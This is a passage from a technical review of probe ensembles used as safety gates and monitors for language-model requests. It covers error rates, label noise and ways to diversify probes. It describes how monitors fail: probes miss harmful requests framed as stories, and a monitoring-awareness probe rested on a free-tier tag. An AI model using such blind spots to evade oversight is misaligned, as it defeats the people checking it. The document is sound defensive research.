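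A 10% miss rate in review lowers the veto threshold about a hundredfold. For example, vetoing a request with a 5% chance of harm has an expected loss of 9.5 units. Sending it to a reviewer with that miss rate has an expected loss of 51 units, 1 for the review and 50 for the risk of a miss. Review that adds little loss itself but misses some attacks is therefore useful mainly for requests that are very unlikely to be harmful.

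This rule is weak because it needs an accurate value of h, and a probe's score isn't a reliable probability. The approval threshold here is one in 10,000, so checking scores near that threshold would take tens of thousands of labelled requests to find a handful of harmful ones. A narrow spread among five probes doesn't help, since all five could give a score of 0.0001 to a group of requests of which 1% are harmful.

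Tong and colleagues point out that methods based on costs give no probabilistic control over error rates. A developer can still use costs to choose the limits on those rates, then test whether the gate meets them.

How much testing is enough can also depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a decision-maker who thinks approving an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. The evidence then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100 toward the lower rate, which takes 915 tests without a failure. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 9,204 tests.

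### Labels that are wrong

All these limits apply to errors as judged by the labels, so wrong labels can make a guarantee false. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this for models that turn questions into database queries. A model abstained when its sampled queries disagreed by more than a conformal threshold, which was meant to keep wrong answers to 10% of all questions.

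The usual label counts an answer as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database. This is lenient because a wrong query can return the right result by coincidence. A stricter label requires the results to match on many databases. Two experts also judged the answers of two models without seeing either label. The table shows the share of questions with a wrong answer when the threshold came from the lenient labels.

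| Judged by | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient labels | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Strict labels | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The conformal method worked as intended, with an error rate just under 10% by the labels it used, but the rate was about twice that by the experts' judgement. The stricter labels weren't a safe substitute, because they gave a lower error rate than the experts did for one model and a higher one for the other. The experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers that the strict labels accepted, and only about 37% of the answers that the strict labels rejected. Some of the reference queries were wrong. The study covers one family of questions, so the size of the gap may not carry over to safety labels.

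For a gate, the most dangerous label errors are subtle attacks marked as benign. Suppose 8% of harmful requests are mislabeled this way, and the gate approves all of them. If it also approves 5% of the other harmful requests, its measured missed-harm rate is 5%, but the true rate is 0.92 × 5% + 8% = 12.6%.

Mislabelling benign requests as harmful is a problem when developers collect harmful examples from live traffic. If an automated labeller makes this error on 0.1% of benign requests, a million requests will yield about 1,000 false examples and at most 100 real ones. A missed-harm rate measured on that set would mostly reflect how the gate treats benign requests.

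Liu and colleagues also found that confidence scores look better when the labels come from the same source as the score. They compared four scores based on agreement among a model's sampled queries, for four models. In all 16 combinations, the score did better under labels from the databases used to build it. Safety probes could similarly look better if the same language model labels both their training and test data. Probes trained from different seeds would learn the same labelling errors, and the test would count their agreement on the mislabelled requests as correct.

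## What can be added to or used in place of seed variation?

The most promising change is to give the ensemble members different inputs, for example by pairing a probe with a classifier that uses the text of the request. Developers can also change how probes extrapolate from the same activations, or directly measure how far a request lies from the training data. Most of the evidence on these options comes from image classification and question answering. With any of them, developers still have to check which cues their probes have learned.

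### Resampled data and random priors

Bootstrapping trains each probe on its own random sample of the training set. The developer draws as many examples as the set contains, putting each one back after drawing it, so each probe is trained on about 63% of the distinct examples. Even penalised linear probes then differ, because each is fitted to slightly different data. Bootstrapping requires only a few more short training runs.

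In the three-dimensional example, five seeds agreed exactly on a harmful request presented as a story, because the training data covered all its directions. Bootstrapping would produce some disagreement on that request. With the coverage and label noise from the Bayesian comparison, the weight on style would vary by about 1/√9 = 0.33 between bootstrap samples, and the request's score would vary by about 0.5. The score of the benign request in an unfamiliar format would vary by only about 0.1 if every probe started from zero, because no sample contains the new feature.

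However, anything missing from the training set is also missing from every sample drawn from it. If alarming words and harm always appear together in the training set, they also do in every sample. The robot predictors that agreed on the slippery floor had also trained on different samples.

A randomised prior function addresses the unfamiliar format instead. Each member's score is the sum of a trained part and a fixed random function that training never changes. For a linear probe with squared loss and a penalty of (λ/2)|w|² on the trained weights, a direction in which the training data have sum of squares S keeps a fraction λ/(S + λ) of its random weight, which is all of it where there are no training data and almost none where there are plenty. The penalty therefore no longer makes every member identical. But the labels don't affect the spread of the members' scores, so it still measures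 only how new the input is. A developer could easily combine random priors with bootstrapping, though there seems to be no published test of either on safety probes.

### Probes trained to disagree

D-BAT trains one network in the usual way, then a second that must fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on separate, unlabelled inputs. If p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities of "harmful" for such an input, the second network's loss includes a penalty proportional to

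−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁))

The penalty for agreement is 1.71 if both networks give a probability of 0.9, but 0.20 if one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. Training the second network to reduce this penalty pushes it toward another cue that also fits the training data.

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) tested D-BAT on handwritten digits whose colour and shape predicted the label equally well. An ordinary network relied on colour and got 12.3% right once the colours were random. The better of two D-BAT networks got 90.2%. On tissue images from a new hospital, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1%, but on pictures of household objects the gain was within the noise. D-BAT ensembles were also less confident about unfamiliar pictures. Most of their top probabilities were below 0.7, while ordinary ensembles gave many such pictures a top probability above 0.9.

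*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, which trains several heads on one shared network, a setup closer to probes on one language model. DivDis makes the heads' predictions on unlabelled data statistically independent. It doesn't aim for complete disagreement, because a head could achieve that by using the same cue as another head and reversing its predictions. The developer then labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that does best on them. In tests where a misleading cue fitted the training labels perfectly, DivDis with four of these extra labels beat two fine-tuning methods with 128. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as usual.

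D-BAT and DivDis both depend heavily on the unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that D-BAT works best when the misleading cue is always wrong on those data, while DivDis works best when it is right half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these conditions. Using the second-best architecture or pretraining method lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and using more than two ensemble members did not meaningfully improve it.

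Raw live traffic would be a bad dataset for D-BAT to use when training probes for a safety gate. Nearly all of it is benign, so D-BAT would push the probes to disagree about requests they should all approve. A better dataset would contain harmless requests that have the suspected cue and harmful requests that lack it.

Neither method can recover information that the frozen model has discarded, and Pagliardini and colleagues point out that this limit applies to any shared encoder. But on the slippery floor, the shared vectors still contained much of the relevant information, and no predictor used it. A predictor trained to disagree on slippery-floor frames might have learned to use it.

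### The price of forced diversity

The main objection to forcing ensemble members to differ is that it can make them worse. Abe and colleagues (2023) tried four ways of rewarding disagreement during training. The rewards lowered accuracy in 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference in another 29%.

Large networks are usually confident and right, and ensemble members can disagree about a confident, correct answer only if at least one of them gets worse. If five probes all give a benign request a score of 0.01, raising one score to 0.5 creates disagreement but also raises the mean to 0.11. Rewards for disagreement can't target only errors, because that would require knowing where the errors are. Abe and colleagues found that most of the predictions on which their ensembles became more diverse would have been correct anyway.

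Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, and probes are small too. But the small networks benefited by being unsure more often. The result may not carry over to a probe that is nearly perfect on familiar requests, because such a probe is in the same position as a large network. D-BAT better addresses the concern about accuracy because it rewards disagreement only on separate data. In the test with unfamiliar pictures, it lowered the ensemble's accuracy on familiar ones only from 92% to 91.2%. A developer can also let the best probe decide between approval and veto, and use a more diverse probe only to trigger review. A bad second probe would then waste reviewers' time but wouldn't change any verdict made without review.

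### Other layers and other models

Probes on different layers take different vectors as input, all of which the language model has already computed. Stacey and colleagues' correctness probes performed similarly on the middle and final layers until the data shifted, when the performance of the final-layer probes fell far more. Probes on these layers should therefore disagree more after a shift, so their disagreement could serve as a warning, but averaging them could give worse results than using the middle-layer probe alone. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) used probes to detect image generators that people had adapted to make child sexual abuse material. For two of the generator families it tested, combining layers beat the best single layer on every measure reported.

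The way a probe combines tokens can also matter. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a deception probe that read only the last token had a ROC-AUC of 0.996 on familiar data, and one that averaged over tokens also scored close to 1. On two new datasets combined, the last-token probe scored 0.571 and the averaging probe scored 0.722.

A probe on a second language model could catch a request that the first model represents badly, just as reward models with different pretraining seeds shared fewer errors. But the second model has to process every request, which uses up most of the compute that probes save. Adding a second model also doesn't fix errors that come from the probes' training data, like the reversed rankings that deception probes gave on all five models.

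### A large model and a small one

Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, propose a cheaper pair, made of a large model and a much smaller "sidekick" with its own pretraining. The combined output is

f = T_large × f_large + T_small × f_small

where the two weights come from validation data. If the small model is useless, its weight can fall to zero.

Across five image test sets, the sidekick typically added 10% to 20% to the computation and improved accuracy, the ranking of errors and selective classification. The smallest sidekicks sometimes lowered accuracy slightly, and weighting the two models equally hurt performance considerably when they were very unequal. When Zhou and colleagues let the large model choose the answer alone and used the pair only for confidence, errors were still easier to detect, so the gain didn't come only from better answers. They have not tested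 the method on text.

They also explain that fine-tuning one pretrained model several times gives so little diversity because the copies tend to settle in the same loss basin, a region of weights around the starting point where the loss stays low. Averaging the weights of such copies often produces a good model, which would be unlikely if the copies had found very different solutions. Earlier work they cite found that several heads on one network, which is what probes on one frozen model are, brought weaker and less consistent benefits than separate networks, and that a single model sometimes did better under shift.

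### A classifier that reads the text

Anthropic's weighted sum of a probe and an LLM classifier has the same form as a Duo. Cunningham and colleagues found it more robust than either part alone, which is the most direct evidence for any option here because it comes from a safety gate. The two parts differ in size, training and inputs, so the gain can't be attributed to any one difference. As in the Gemini cascade, the LLM doesn't have to run on every request, but then it can't catch requests that the probe confidently approves by mistake.

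Comparing probes with text classifiers that need much less compute might also help. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared probes with classifiers that only counted words. On prompts with misleadingly dangerous vocabulary, the best word classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.728, and the probes had 0.878 to 0.931. On a second dataset, the best word classifier had 0.640, and the probes had 0.669 to 0.840. The probes clearly used more than vocabulary, but for one of the four models the advantage almost disappeared on the second dataset.

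In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), linear probes on reworded prompts did no better than classifiers using sentence embeddings, the vectors that a separate small model produces to summarise a text. A developer could add such a classifier to a group of probes without lowering the group's average performance. But equal scores don't show whether the classifier would miss different attacks from those the probes miss.

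A further advantage of an LLM that judges requests from written instructions is that a developer who widens the definition of harm can change the instructions the same day. The LLM may then disagree with probes trained on the old labels, and those disagreements would show which requests need new labels.

### Distance from the training data

If the purpose of disagreement is to detect unfamiliar inputs, a developer can measure unfamiliarity directly. The Mahalanobis distance of an activation vector x from the training data is

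D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the mean of the training activations and Σ their covariance matrix. If the directions are uncorrelated, this means dividing the deviation in each direction by the standard deviation there, then combining the results as in Pythagoras' theorem.

Suppose the 99 training examples in the three-dimensional example average zero, with standard deviations of 1 for attack vocabulary and 0.3 for style. The harmful story, at (−1, 1.5, 0), is then about 5.1 units from the average, almost entirely because of its style. The benign request is even farther away because the training data don't vary at all in its new direction, so the developer has to add a small constant to the variances to avoid dividing by zero. The distance flags both requests but doesn't show which one the probe gets wrong. That may be why abstaining based on distance worked so badly in the studies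 of familiar images and molecules. Computing the distance takes only one matrix calculation per request.

Stacey and colleagues use this distance to decide how far to trust a correctness probe. Their method, Hybrid Back-Off, ranks each new answer's distance against those of the training examples, giving a value R from 0 to 1. It then takes a weighted average of the probe's ranking and the ranking by sequence probability, which needs no training. The weight on sequence probability is R + 0.5 for R up to 0.5. An answer at R = 0.2 therefore gets 70% of its score from sequence probability. If an answer is farther out than half the training examples, its score comes entirely from sequence probability.

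On short answers from Llama, this method scored 0.66 on familiar data, better than the probe (0.63) or sequence probability (0.57) alone. It scored 0.61 under the mildest shift. Under the three stronger shifts, it stopped using the probe, so it avoided the probe's failure but only matched sequence probability (0.57). For Gemma, it did slightly worse than sequence probability under the mildest shift (0.61 compared with 0.64). On long answers, where sequence probability is uninformative, it lowered Llama's score on familiar data from 0.32 to 0.20 and scored near zero under every shift.

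A safety gate would need a fallback that works on unfamiliar requests, most likely an LLM classifier. It would also need to switch from the probe to the fallback later, since the published version stops using the probe on roughly half of familiar inputs. That version ranks a whole test set at once, so a live gate would have to rank each request against stored examples instead.

Similarity-distance-magnitude activations build distance into the classifier's probability. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, trains a small network on frozen hidden states and finds the training examples nearest to each new input. Similarity, q, counts how many of the nearest examples in a row have the predicted label and were themselves classified correctly. Distance, d, falls from 1 to 0 as the nearest example gets farther away. Magnitude is the usual score. With two classes and a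 gap of m between their scores, the probability of the leading class is

1 / (1 + (2 + q)^(−d × m))

A gap of 4 between two logits would ordinarily give a probability of 98%. With q = 50 and d = 0.9, the same gap gives more than 99.99%, but with q = 0 and d = 0.1 it gives only 57%. The system has to store the training examples and search them for every request.

Schmaltz, who works at the company Reexpress AI, trained classifiers on film reviews and tested them on social media posts, with a target accuracy of 95%. These are the results with hidden states from the language model Mixtral 8x7B:

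| Method | Posts accepted | Accuracy on accepted posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability threshold | 9% | 87% |
| Conformal prediction sets | 32% | 77% |
| Bayesian last layer | 12% | 96% |
| Similarity-distance-magnitude | 2% | 95% |

The new method met its target by rejecting almost all the posts. The Bayesian layer accepted six times as many at about the same accuracy, although only 79% of its "negative" verdicts were right. The new method doesn't reject everything by default, since it accepted 74% of film reviews with 99% accuracy. But a gate that rejected almost everything after a shift would be safe only if reviewers could handle nearly all the traffic.

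### Removing a suspected cue

A developer can check for shared shortcuts before deployment by deleting a suspected cue from the test prompts and scoring the probe again. In one reported case, a probe meant to detect whether a language model believed it was being monitored had a ROC-AUC of 1.00. Deleting a single tag marking the user as free-tier lowered it to 0.50, which is chance level, while deleting a random stretch of text of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. If probes trained from different seeds had all relied on the tag, they would have agreed on every prompt, and their agreement would have looked like strong evidence.

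The result has a second possible explanation. The tag also let the model infer that it was being monitored, so deleting it may have removed that belief along with the cue. A stronger test keeps the cue and changes the meaning. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) turned harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, such as "How to make a bread" in place of "How to make a bomb". Probes that were at least 98% accurate on the original test data classified only 8% to 37% of the edited prompts correctly. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts on two of the datasets, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the phrasing had caused many of the errors. These probes were support vector machines, whose training is convex, so probes trained from new seeds would have made practically the same mistakes.

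The check requires only some editing, but it finds only the cues that someone thinks to test. The edited prompts can also serve as unlabelled data for D-BAT and DivDis, because they separate the cue from the harm, as that data should.

### The options compared

| Method | What it varies or measures | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped data | Training examples | Verdicts that rest on few or noisy examples | A misleading cue present throughout the training set |
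| Randomised priors | Fixed random part of each member | Directions with little or no training data | New attacks made of familiar features |
| D-BAT and DivDis | Cues that members use | Requests on which two plausible rules conflict | Cues missing from the activations or the unlabelled data |
| Other layers | Activations within one model | Some shifts that affect layers differently | Information that every layer lacks, labelling errors |
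| Other base models | The model that represents the request | Requests that one model represents badly | Errors from shared training data |
| LLM that reads the text | Input, size and training | Some confident probe errors, and policy changes if its instructions are current | Attacks that fool both, or that the probe approves before the LLM runs |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the training activations | Unusual activations | Which unusual requests the probe gets wrong |
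| Hybrid Back-Off | Reliance on the probe | Inputs too unfamiliar for the probe | Errors of the fallback |
| Similarity-distance-magnitude | Nearby examples, distance and score | Requests without close, correctly classified neighbours | Attacks that resemble benign training examples |
| Cue removal | The test prompt | Reliance on a suspected cue | Cues that nobody suspects |
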